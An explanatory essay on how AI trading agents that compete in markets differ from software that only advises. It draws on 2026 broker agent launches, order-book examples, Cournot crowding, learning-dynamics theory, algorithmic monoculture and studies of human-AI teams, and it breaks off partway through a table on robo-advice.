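# Why competing algorithms behave differently from advising ones, with evidence from financial trading

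## What separates an algorithm that advises from one that competes?

Some algorithms give a forecast or a recommendation and leave the decision to a person. For example, software marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray, and a radiologist decides whether to send the patient for a biopsy. Other algorithms act on their owner's behalf, among people and programs with different aims. Financial markets have one of the longest records of this second kind. Programs have traded shares and currencies there for decades, often with another program on the opposite side of the trade.

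An advising algorithm gives a forecast or recommendation to a person, who makes the decision. A competing algorithm acts for its owner in a multi-agent setting, where several independent decision-makers, whether people or algorithms, affect one another's results.

Past data is a better test of an algorithm that advises than of one that competes. A hospital can score X-ray software on old scans whose diagnoses doctors have since confirmed, because a tumour does not change when the software gets better at finding it. A bank learns less from scoring a trading program on last year's prices, because the program was not trading then and its orders might have changed those prices.

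### Three tests

An algorithm that advises differs from one that competes in who takes the final action (a person or the software), whether the result depends on what other participants choose, and whether those participants change what they do because of the algorithm.

X-ray software is clearly an adviser, because the radiologist decides what to do and nobody else's choices affect whether a patch on the image is a tumour. A thermostat acts without anyone's approval, but it has no rivals, so autonomy alone does not make software a competitor. Navigation apps are harder to classify. The driver decides whether to take the suggested back road, which makes the app an adviser, but the length of the trip depends on how many other drivers take the same road. If the app sends everyone that way, the extra traffic makes the route a bad choice.

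When a trader's results depend on what other people do, those people usually respond to the trader's actions too, but not always. Somebody who buys ten shares in a large company pays a price set by other people's trading, and none of those people will notice the purchase. If the same person tried to buy a tenth of the company, sellers would raise their prices long before the purchase was complete.

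| Case | Who takes the final action | Does the result depend on others' choices? | Do others respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray software | The radiologist | No | No |
| Thermostat | The software | No | No |
| Navigation app | The driver | Yes | Yes, if many drivers use it |
| Small share order that software drafts and a client approves | The client | Yes | Hardly |
| Software trading a small account alone | The software | Yes | Hardly |
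| Software trading large amounts at high speed | The software | Yes | Yes, often within milliseconds |

In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) review machines that influence other actors, human or machine, and are open to their influence in turn. They leave out recommender systems, which they class with background infrastructure. Where many such machines and people interact, they argue, nobody can work out the collective result from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone. The review also covers pricing algorithms, which recommend a price to a human manager at some firms and set the price directly at others. Whether the manager or the algorithm makes the final decision, the price then competes with those of rival firms.

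### One model in several roles

Whether an algorithm advises or competes has little to do with the software itself, as retail brokers, the firms through which ordinary people buy shares, showed in 2026. That year they began to open customers' accounts to AI agents, which are language models connected to other software so that they can take actions as well as write text. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026) reported on a study by the trade publication Finance Magnates, which counted at least ten brokers and platform vendors that made such connections between January and June. Nine of the ten named the same model, Anthropic's Claude, and five named OpenAI's ChatGPT. The study sorted the launches by whether the broker let the agent read an account, draft orders for the client's approval, or trade alone.

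An agent with read access can look at an account and discuss it. *Talk to Your Portfolio* (Praissman, 2026) describes how this works at Interactive Brokers, where clients can allow or block Claude's access to their balances, orders and positions. A client might ask which holdings have lost money this year. Whether the answer is right or wrong, it can affect the market only if the client trades.

An algorithm that drafts trades is one step closer to competing than one that only gives advice. When Interactive Brokers (2026) connected Claude to its clients' accounts on June 1, it promised that clients would approve every trade. Claude writes a trade instruction, which waits under a separate tab, and Interactive Brokers sends it to the market as an order only after the client approves it. Later that month the company added ChatGPT and Grok, along with options and futures (contracts whose value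 follows the price of something else), and according to Finance Magnates it kept the approval step.

The US brokerage Robinhood went further on May 27, 2026, when it let customers connect an outside agent to a separate account and have it trade there (Robinhood, 2026). The agent could spend only the money the customer had put into that account, and at first it could buy only shares. The customer received a notification of each trade and could disconnect the agent at any time. Agents were to show a preview of an order "when appropriate", but Robinhood warned in its disclosures that an agent might trade without the customer's input on each transaction. A company executive quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents* (2026) described the first users as early adopters who would bring their own tools.

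An agent at Robinhood can be both an adviser and a trader for the same customer, using the same model. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including past orders, but can trade only in a dedicated account, so it can at most advise on the main portfolio.

The technical step between the roles is small. Most of these brokers use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets a model call functions in another company's software. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, a support page for customers, lists separate functions for fetching current share prices, simulating an order and returning any warnings, and placing the order. An agent that stops after the simulation and reports back has only given advice, but it needs just one more function call to trade. The model is the same in both cases, so inspecting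 it alone could not show which role it plays.

Approval settings have changed since May, and accounts of them conflict. In September, Robinhood announced agents that run inside its own app, with a choice of models. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, described approval of each trade as something users can opt for. Robinhood (2026), however, said approval is on by default and customers can turn it off at any time. Robinhood's product page and PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) give the same default, so it is safe to accept the company's version. Approval is looser for outside agents. After the September announcement, the comparison site Finder reported that Robinhood was still extending its approval setting to them and that some customers did not yet have it. Those customers can tell an agent whether to ask before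 it trades.

A customer who switches off approvals turns an advising algorithm into a competing one without changing any code, because the algorithm then takes the final action. PYMNTS notes that the customer bears the losses under either setting. The distinction is less clear when someone approves every draft unread, since that person takes the final action only formally. How well people filter advice from software is an empirical question.

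### What happens to an order after approval

Approval determines who acts, but it doesn't affect the other participants in the market. Following an order until it trades helps show why.

Most share trading on exchanges runs through an order book, the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell, ranked by price. Suppose the book for some thinly traded company looks like this:

| Side | Price | Shares |
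|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | $10.05 | 500 |
| Offer to sell | $10.03 | 200 |
| Offer to sell | $10.02 | 100 |
| Offer to buy | $10.00 | 150 |
| Offer to buy | $9.99 | 300 |

The highest price offered by a buyer is $10.00, and the lowest price offered by a seller is $10.02. The two-cent gap is the bid-ask spread. Some of these offers probably belong to a market maker, a trader who stands ready to buy and sell and earns the spread. A market maker that buys 100 shares at $10.00 and sells them at $10.02 makes $2. Its risk is that the price falls while it holds the shares, or that the seller knew something it did not.

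Now an agent sees a price of $10.02 and recommends buying 250 shares, and the customer approves. The order is a market order, which trades at once at the best prices available. (A limit order sets the worst price the customer will accept, and waits in the book if nobody will trade at that price.) The market order buys all 100 shares offered at $10.02 and 150 of the 200 offered at $10.03. The customer pays $2,506.50, or $10.026 a share, and the cheapest remaining offer is now $10.03.

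That rise is the order's price impact, the change in price that the order itself causes. Its size depends on liquidity, which is how much traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price far. If 10,000 shares had been on offer at $10.02, the same order would not have moved the price.

Suppose a second customer gets the same recommendation from the same agent at the same moment, but takes a minute longer to approve it. If nobody has added or withdrawn an offer, the second order gets the last 50 shares at $10.03 and 200 more at $10.05. It costs $2,511.50, which is $5 more than the first customer paid. A limit order at $10.02 would have bought nothing and joined the queue of buy orders. The two recommendations were equally good when the agent made them, but the first customer's purchase made the second one worse.

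The sellers may also respond. A market maker that has just sold 100 shares at once may suspect that the buyer has news, and raise both its buying and selling prices by a cent or two. If it does, the second customer pays even more, and the rise may last. If new sellers arrive at $10.02, the price falls back. The order book at the time of the first purchase does not show which will happen, because that depends on how the other traders interpret the purchase.

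Real retail orders often take a different route. Robinhood charges no commission on shares and, according to The Information, earns revenue from the trading firms and exchanges to which it sends customers' orders. A trading firm that receives an order can fill it from its own stock of shares, at a price tied to the best public offers, so the order may never appear in a public book. A professional still takes the other side of the trade. Trading firms typically base what they pay for orders on what they expect to earn from them. If agents' orders turned out to be less profitable to fill than people's, the firms could respond, more slowly, by offering less for them.

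In the demonstration that Roberts watched, a sample instruction was to buy $200 of Ford stock. An order that small has no detectable effect on the price of such a heavily traded share. The price it gets depends on other traders, and they don't react to it. But the price could move if very many agents running on the same model sent the same order in the same minute, and the effect would be much the same whether or not their owners had approved the orders first.

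Software that drafts orders for approval is therefore an advising algorithm working in a multi-agent setting. A reviewer can assess whether its analysis of a company was sound, as with any adviser, but whether the customer made money depends partly on people who had no contact with the software.

### Carrying out a trade and choosing one

The phrase "trading algorithm" covers two jobs. An execution algorithm carries out a decision that a person has already made. If a pension fund decides to buy a million shares, sending the whole order at once would use up the shares offered at the lowest prices and drive up the price, so the fund's software splits the order into small pieces and spreads them over hours or days. The software chooses when to buy, at what price and in what amounts. It competes with other traders in making these choices, because those who spot its pattern can buy ahead of it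 and sell to it at a higher price.

Other algorithms choose the trades themselves. A market maker's software decides from moment to moment what prices to quote, and a hedge fund's may decide which companies to buy. The sample instructions for Robinhood's agents differ in how much they leave the agent to decide. One is to buy $100 of a certain share whenever its price drops 2% or more in a day, which leaves almost nothing. Another is to read the news and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. Robinhood also plans standing instructions called Loops, under which an agent could look for opportunities while the customer sleeps. The agent can place the trade in all three cases, but a loss would mostly reflect the customer's rule in the first and the agent's judgment in the other two.

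High-frequency trading is automated trading that depends on reacting within milliseconds or less. Exchanges commonly fill offers at the same price in order of arrival, so faster firms trade first. Speed also helps a market maker withdraw its old prices before others trade on them. If news makes the company in the example worth $10.10, the first to buy the 100 shares offered at $10.02 gains about $8 at the expense of the seller who was too slow to withdraw the offer. Language models usually take seconds to compose an answer, and a customer's approval can take minutes, so the retail agents of 2026 don't compete on speed, though they trade in markets where other firms do.

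### How much trading is automated

Estimates of how much trading is high-frequency depend heavily on what is counted. In 2014 the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, published a study of 100 shares across nine countries, using data from May 2013. Firms whose main business was high-frequency trading accounted for 24% of the value traded. The share rose to 43% when the regulator instead identified traders by how quickly they changed or cancelled their orders, which also captured fast trading inside investment banks. By number of orders, the two methods gave 58% and 76%, because fast traders send many orders that they cancel before anyone trades with them.

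These figures are more than a decade old, so they don't give the exact share today. They also exclude slower automation, such as the pension fund's execution algorithm, so the automated share of trading in those markets must have been higher than the high-frequency share. Still, the regulator's own data show that software played a large part in stock trading long before anyone connected a language model to a brokerage account.

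Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood's platform nearly 30 million times a day. Robinhood claimed only that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day, and looking up a share price counts as using a tool. The number of trades must be far smaller. Finder cites later figures from the company of about 200,000 agent accounts and more than $1.6 billion traded in total, or roughly $8,000 per account. Thirty million trades in a single day would add up to that total at about $53 each. The total also does not separate trades that a customer approved from trades that an agent made alone.

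### Which test matters where

Studies that compare algorithms with people measure different things, so a result from one may not apply to another. When researchers test whether a doctor decides better with software than without it, the relevant difference is who acts, because the illness is the same either way. When a trading strategy profits in a simulation but loses money among rivals, it fails because its results depend on what the rivals do and the rivals respond to it. Laboratory markets that mix people with trading programs mainly test response, since people may trade differently against a program. Studies of ordinary trading days examine what happens to prices and spreads when many algorithms' results depend on one another.

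Crashes depend on programs responding to one another, with each program's sale giving the next a reason to sell. Restraint from competition that programs learn also depends on such responses, because it can last only if each program's behaviour depends on what its rivals did before. Whether algorithms trade more alike than people depends on how independent their decisions are. This question arises even where a person approves every order, because a thousand customers who approve the same draft send a thousand identical orders. For regulators, whether a person or a program acts bears on who should answer for a loss. According to Chmiel, regulators had written no rules specifically for retail trading agents by June 2026. Whether testing one program by itself can predict how it will behave in a market depends on the other participants.

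## Why can a strategy that works alone fail among rivals?

Suppose a trading program correctly calculates that a share is $1.00 too cheap. Its owner can buy before the rest of the market notices, but every thousand shares bought raises the price by $0.01. For simplicity, assume that all buyers pay the final price, although in a real order book a large buyer would pay slightly less for the first shares. When the market price later reaches the share's true value, the buyers earn the difference between that value and the price they paid.

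Let q be the number of shares that one trader buys, in thousands, and Q the number that everybody buys together. The price rises by λQ, where λ (lambda) is the price impact of a thousand shares, here $0.01. If v is the original error in the price, here $1.00, the trader gains v − λQ on each share:

profit = q(v − λQ)

Since q is in thousands of shares, the profit is in thousands of dollars.

With no rivals, Q equals q and the profit is q(1 − 0.01q). A trader who buys 40 thousand shares raises the price by $0.40, gains $0.60 on each share and earns $24,000. Buying 60 thousand shares also earns $24,000, because the gain per share falls to $0.40. The trader earns the most, $25,000, by buying 50 thousand shares and gaining $0.50 on each. In general, profit stops growing when v − 2λq reaches zero, so a lone trader earns the most by buying v/(2λ).

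If a second trader gets the same forecast and also buys 50 thousand shares, together they raise the price by the full $1.00 and earn nothing. If a third does the same, the price rises by $1.50, so the share ends up $0.50 too expensive and each trader loses $25,000. The forecast is right in every case, and a developer who tested the rule "buy 50 thousand" in a market without rivals would find no fault in it.

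*Market force, ecology and evolution* derives a more general form of this crowding effect, in which agents that use the same trading strategy lower one another's profits, even if they follow trends. But if a trader buys first and announces it afterwards, others who follow push up the price of shares the trader already owns.

### What changes when the traders adjust

A trader who expects a rival to buy r thousand shares should buy fewer than 50 thousand. The profit from buying q thousand is then q(1 − 0.01r − 0.01q), which is highest at q = 50 − r/2. If the rival buys 50 thousand, the trader does best by buying 25 thousand.

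Two traders can both be making their best reply only if q = 50 − q/2, which gives 33.3 thousand shares each. The price rises by about $0.67 and each trader earns about $11,100. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing strategy alone. A trader who went up to 40 thousand shares would earn about $10,700, and one who went down to 30 thousand would earn $11,000. (If both bought only 25 thousand they would earn $12,500 each, but either could then gain by buying more, so restraint of that kind needs some further support.)

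By the same steps, each of N traders buys v/((N+1)λ) and earns v²/((N+1)²λ), and the price closes N/(N+1) of the gap. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (2011) gives the same formulas for the last round of trading in a market where several people know a share's true value.

| Traders | Each buys (thousand shares) | Price rises by | Each earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | $0.50 | $25,000 |
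| Two, not adjusting | 50 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Three, not adjusting | 50 | $1.50 | −$25,000 |
| Two in equilibrium | 33.3 | $0.67 | $11,100 |
| Three in equilibrium | 25 | $0.75 | $6,250 |
| Ten in equilibrium | 9.1 | $0.91 | $830 |

Competition reduces these traders' profits but improves price efficiency, which is how closely prices reflect the available information about value. A lone trader leaves the share price $0.50 below its true value, while ten in equilibrium leave it $0.09 below. The people who sell to them also lose less, because their combined loss from selling below the true value equals the traders' combined profit, which falls from $25,000 with one trader to about $8,300 with ten.

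Adding traders does not make the price overshoot the true value as long as they adjust to each other's buying. In equilibrium, even a thousand traders would leave the price just short of that value. In the table, the price overshoots because three traders each buy as if they were alone. Two such traders would bring the price exactly to the true value and make no profit.

Richer models give similar results. In economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model, a single informed trader spreads purchases over many rounds, so the information reaches the price gradually. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, gave the same information to several traders, who compete so aggressively that the price reflects most of it very quickly. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Anticipatory Portfolio Optimization*, adds a dislike of risk, which makes each trader buy less, and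 finds that total purchases still approach the amount that closes the whole gap as the number of traders grows.

*Trading with the Crowd* (2021) models traders who each have a large order to complete and who all see the same price forecast. In equilibrium, each trader adjusts the forecast for the price movement that the others' orders have caused, so a forecast of a $1.00 gap is worth less to a trader who knows that somebody else is acting on it.

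A trader can profit by not adjusting to its rival. If one trader buys 50 thousand shares regardless of what the other does, and the other responds by buying 25 thousand, the first earns $12,500 and the second $6,250. If both buy 50 thousand, they earn nothing. So even in a game this simple, how well a strategy does depends on the rival, and the traders still need some way to reach the equilibrium.

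### Adjusting at the same time

Traders can adjust to their rivals by trial and correction, each making the best reply to what the others bought in the previous round. If two traders start by buying 50 thousand shares each, they both move to 25 thousand, then 37.5, then 31.3, then 34.4, and soon settle near 33.3 thousand.

Three traders who do this never settle. After each buys 50 thousand shares, each sees that the other two bought 100 thousand in total, concludes that there is nothing left to gain, and buys none. In the next round, each sees that nobody bought, so all three buy 50 thousand again. The price swings between $0.50 too high and $1.00 too low. Four traders fail to settle even when they start close to equilibrium. If each begins at 21 thousand shares, just above the equilibrium of 20 thousand, the swings widen until all four alternate between buying 50 thousand shares each and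 buying none.

Economists know this pattern from Cournot's model of competing producers, in which each firm chooses how much to make and higher total output lowers the price. Its profit formula is the same as the one above. Villanova, Paradís and colleagues (2012) trace the result to Theocharis (1960), who found that the model is stable with two sellers, oscillates with three and is unstable with more. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, proved that simultaneous best replies in this model lead either to an equilibrium or to a cycle that repeats every two rounds. Their proof allows firms to have different costs but not to produce negative amounts.

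Small changes to the procedure remove the problem. Liu and colleagues note that the firms reach the equilibrium if they take turns. Three traders who each start at 50 thousand shares and move only halfway towards their best reply also reach the equilibrium of 25 thousand, in one step. Differences between the traders may also help. *Local stability of the Cournot solution with increasing heterogeneous competitors* (2015) found that when firms use different decision rules, adding competitors can make the equilibrium stable under a wider range of conditions.

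A dislike of risk can also help the traders settle. In Noguer i Alonso's model, traders who allow for their own effect on the price always settle if there are three or fewer of them, even when all adjust at once. With more than three, they settle only if price impact is small enough relative to their dislike of risk and the riskiness of the share. Traders who ignore their own effect are less stable, and the largest price impact at which they still settle shrinks in proportion to their number.

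### Learning while the others learn

The traders described so far know the share's value, how much an order moves the price and what everyone bought last time. A program that learns by trial and error starts with much less information. In reinforcement learning, actions that earned more reward become more likely, so a program might try different order sizes and record what each one earned.

An algorithm's record of past results goes out of date when its rival is also learning. Buying 50,000 shares earns $25,000 if the rival buys none, $12,500 if the rival buys 25,000, and nothing if the rival buys 50,000. The average of these results covers several versions of the rival, most of which no longer exist. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning with several agents, the best action in a given situation changes over time because the other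 agents keep updating, even if the environment itself is constant. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), this invalidates the mathematical guarantees that standard learning methods will settle on a good strategy, because those guarantees assume fixed surroundings.

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no "uncoupled" learning rule, however clever, guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium, even within small families of games that have only one equilibrium each. They called a rule uncoupled if the way a player adjusts depends only on what everyone is currently doing and on that player's own payoffs, not on the payoffs of the others. This is a mild restriction for a market, where traders can see prices and some trades but not one another's profit calculations. The proof doesn't assume that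 players try to earn more, so the result doesn't depend on how sensible they are.

A game in which three players each choose heads or tails shows why. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. A player who succeeds earns 1 with tails and an amount close to 1 with heads, and a player who fails earns nothing. The only equilibrium is for all three to choose at random. If the amount for heads is 1 for everybody, each should pick heads half the time. If it rises to 1.1 for the third player, the first must pick heads 52.4% of the time, since only this makes the third player's two options equally good. The other two stay at 50%.

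Under an uncoupled rule, the first player cannot tell these games apart, because only the third player's payoffs differ. Suppose the first player is at 52.4% and the others are at 50%. This is the equilibrium of the second game, so a rule that converges must leave the first player at 52.4%. It must then do the same in the original game, where the first player's equilibrium is 50%. The same argument applies to every nearby percentage and to each player, so no player's own departure from equilibrium creates any pull back towards it. The growth rates of small departures therefore add up to zero, but play can settle only if all of them are negative.

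The proof assumes that players adjust smoothly and continuously, without randomness, and respond only to the present state of play. Hart and Mas-Colell also list kinds of games in which uncoupled rules do work, including two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and two-player potential games, in which a single quantity rises whenever either player improves its own result. The $1.00 example has the same form as the Cournot game, which is a potential game, so it is one of the easier cases. In these kinds of games, a player can infer something about the other's payoffs from its own. Uncoupled rules can also reach a correlated equilibrium, a looser condition in which players may coordinate their choices, for example through a shared signal.

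### How much the theorem rules out

Uncoupled rules not covered by the theorem do approach a Nash equilibrium, but they can be too slow to be practical. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proved that in the worst case the number of rounds they need grows exponentially with the number of players, even if each player has only two options and an approximate equilibrium is enough.

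The worst case may be rare, though. In *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2026) studied all games of a given size in which no player is ever indifferent between two options and at least one equilibrium involves no randomising. They considered a simple uncoupled rule in which each player makes the best reply to the last round but sometimes repeats its previous choice. As the number of players grows, the share of these games in which the rule can fail shrinks towards zero. With three players and very many options each, the share is at most about 1.3%.

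Timing matters here as well. Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, found that if players take turns in a fixed order, best replies reach an equilibrium of this kind in almost no large games. If the order is random, they reach one in almost all large games that have one. (In potential games the order makes essentially no difference.)

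These results count every possible game equally, but payoffs in real markets are not drawn at random. The results do show that Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem is no reason to expect learning to fail in any particular market. The theorem removes the general guarantee, so a firm that wants to know whether its program will settle down among rivals has to study the market where the program will compete.

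Other researchers have studied whether any rule, uncoupled or not, always converges to equilibrium. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) described games in which every rule fails to converge to the equilibria. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the proof relies on a game with coincidental ties between payoffs and on a demanding definition of convergence. In games without such ties, convergent rules do exist. The simplest is to pick an equilibrium and move everyone straight towards it, but this requires finding an equilibrium first, and computer scientists have good reason to think that no efficient method can do that for every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if the individual steps of any convergent rule could be computed efficiently, equilibria could be found efficiently too. They also show why the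 usual methods of proof are unlikely to confirm this.

### Games with many possible moves

In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) explored what learning programs do when they don't settle. They simulated pairs of learners in games with 50 possible moves for each player, drawing the payoffs at random and controlling how closely one player's gains matched the other's losses. Children soon find the equilibrium of noughts and crosses, but nobody knows the equilibrium of chess, and Galla and Farmer suspected that financial markets are more like chess.

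Their learners use a rule that experimental economists have fitted to human behaviour. Each player keeps a score for every move and updates it after each step:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + what the move would have earned

Here α is the rate of forgetting. When α is zero, the player weighs all past results equally, and when α is one, it uses only the latest. The player then picks each move i with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is that move's score and β sets how strongly the player favours high scores.

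In the simulations, both players typically settled on a fixed strategy when the game was close to zero-sum and they forgot quickly. When the payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, the strategies usually kept changing, either in a repeating cycle or chaotically. Chaotic play follows fixed rules but is unpredictable in practice because tiny initial differences grow. A player could be very likely to choose a move for a short while and then almost never choose it for a long time. The most complicated behaviour appeared when the payoffs were moderately opposed and memories were long, and Galla and Farmer wrote that they did not understand why.

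The players' total earnings also alternated between quiet periods and bursts of large changes, much as share prices do. Galla and Farmer suggested that this may be a general feature of complicated games rather than something peculiar to finance. The resemblance is weak evidence about markets, because their game has two players and no prices, orders or news, and many other processes produce bursts.

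The simulations also simplify learning. Each player updates the scores of all 50 moves, including those it did not play, and reacts to the opponent's exact mix of moves instead of a few observed ones. Galla and Farmer compared their settings with estimates from experiments on people and concluded that real decisions may well fall near or inside the chaotic range. But most of those experiments used small games, so their conclusion is an extrapolation.

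Adding players seems to make programs less likely to settle. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extended the model beyond two players. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025) reviews research in which failure to settle became the norm as the number of players grew. It studies Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. Earlier experiments had found that as few as five Q-learners could fail to settle when they rarely tried new actions. But the paper also finds that even a large population can settle if each program interacts directly with only a few others. An exchange is close to the opposite arrangement, because everyone who trades a share affects the same price.

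*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists cycles and chaos among the dangers of systems that adapt to one another, and notes that developers still build and test AI systems in isolation. Such tests would miss this instability, because a program that never settles on a strategy among other learners may do so against a fixed opponent.

### When rivals take the same advice

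The three traders who lost $25,000 each were programs, but they could just as well have been people following the same adviser's correct forecast. Advice can also do harm without moving prices, if rivals share it.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed this with a model of hiring. Monoculture here means that many formally independent decision-makers use the same model or data. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm. The human evaluators make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

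Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A human evaluator puts the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Under the Mallows model, one of the two ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, a ranking becomes less likely with each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. A firm can then expect to hire someone worth, on average:

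| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

A firm is better off with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and get 61.8. They would have got 62.1 if both had kept their evaluators.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm hires the algorithm's second choice, and if the algorithm has overrated somebody, the same mistake affects both hires. With its own evaluator, the second firm would get an independent assessment of the remaining candidates. It also does better when the first firm is less accurate, because a good candidate is then more likely to be still available.

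Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that whenever these two effects are present, however good the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves both worse off. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower because each driver has reason to use it. A navigation app can cause a similar problem by sending every driver down the same back road.

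The harm in the table is about half a percent, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between roughly 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, using the algorithm is no longer in both firms' interest, and above it, both gain from sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, in which the average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. They also describe a standard ranking model in which sharing makes no difference, and a case with 15 candidates in which a firm prefers its rival's ranking to an equally accurate independent one.

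Earlier work left open how much value could be lost when competing firms each choose their own source of advice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a bound for any number of firms and sources, under two conditions. In equilibrium, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best that any choice of advice could achieve, provided that no candidate has negative value and that, roughly speaking, each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. When sources break the second condition badly enough, the loss has no limit. The paper calls the result reassuring, but the guarantee is not very reassuring by itself because it still allows half the value to be lost. The small losses in the worked examples are better grounds for reassurance, at least about hiring.

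The problem with shared advice is harder to fix in trading than in hiring. A perfect ranking would end the problem in the hiring model, because the two firms would hire the two best candidates. The forecast in the $1.00 example was already perfect, and the traders lost money because each bought as much as if nobody else had the forecast. A broker whose customers all consult the same model therefore can't protect them by making its forecasts more accurate. The recommended amount would also have to depend on how many other people are about to receive the advice and how similar their trades will be.

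## How well do algorithms do as advisers to human judgment?

How well customers can protect themselves by approving an agent's trades depends on how well they can tell good software advice from bad. Experimenters have mostly studied this outside finance, with one person and one adviser. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, which writes text or makes images. On average, people with AI did better than people alone. But where experimenters had also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

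The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and creative quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread, with a correction for small samples. The average gain from adding AI was a g of 0.53. If people working alone averaged 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, that gain would raise their average to 65.3. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would then beat about 70% of the people without it.

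The combination did worse than the better partner working alone, with a g of −0.35. If that partner averaged 70 on the same test, the combination would average 66.5. This figure is based on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because when a person and an AI are equally good, one of them will still score higher by chance, and that one becomes the standard.

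The same three researchers had found much the same with older systems in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results published between January 2020 and June 2023, mostly on non-generative software. Combinations of people and software beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The uncertainty ranges of the old and new estimates overlap, so the larger shortfall in 2026 doesn't show that combinations are getting worse. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cautioned that the 2024 figures might not describe work with current models. The three researchers' newer analysis removes much of that doubt, because it covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the old one.

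### What makes the combination better or worse

In the 2026 analysis, AI helped people most when it was better than they were at the task, mainly in decision tasks, where people choose among set options. In the 2024 analysis, human-AI combinations fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was the stronger partner, but beat both partners by 0.46 when the person was stronger. These findings are compatible because a weak performer has the most to gain from a strong adviser but would usually gain even more by copying it.

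In the 2026 results, people also did better when they and the AI handled separate parts of a task, or when the AI explained its answers. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 results. Both 2026 findings are tentative because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that share one feature often share others, which makes it hard to tell which feature mattered.

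They also acknowledge other limits. More than 90% of the variation between results came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular job. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished. Excluding eight unusual experiments shrinks the shortfall against the better partner from 0.35 to 0.20, though it remains statistically significant. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

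### Knowing when to trust the advice

People sometimes follow wrong advice and sometimes override right advice. One experiment described in the 2024 analysis suggests that their ability to tell right advice from wrong depends on how good they are at the task themselves. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and classified images of birds, with the same kind of AI help for both tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in each.

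When people judged the hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI advice. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so for every 100 reviews, people rejected four more of its right answers than its wrong ones. When people judged the bird images, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI advice. The AI alone misjudged 27 of every 100 images, so people must have corrected at least 17 of its mistakes.

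Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who outperform the AI overall are also better at deciding when to trust it. If they are right, brokers that rely on customers to approve trades have a problem, because a customer who knows less about shares than the agent does is poorly placed to catch its mistakes.

Margondai and colleagues describe automatic acceptance as the main way teams of people and AI fail. In investing experiments, however, people have more often ignored advice or followed it only partly.

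### Advice to investors

In *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026) tested what people do with advice that is correct by design. They recruited 1,000 people in the UK, of whom 742 joined a ten-week investment game with £50 each in experimental money. A hundred randomly chosen players received the final value of their portfolios in real money. One group invested without help, and another got a weekly recommendation. For a third group, the software carried out its recommendation unless the investor overrode it. The recommendations reflected each person's appetite for risk, which the researchers had measured by asking them to choose among five lotteries.

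| | No advice | Advice only | Advice carried out by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks in which investors adjusted their portfolio in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
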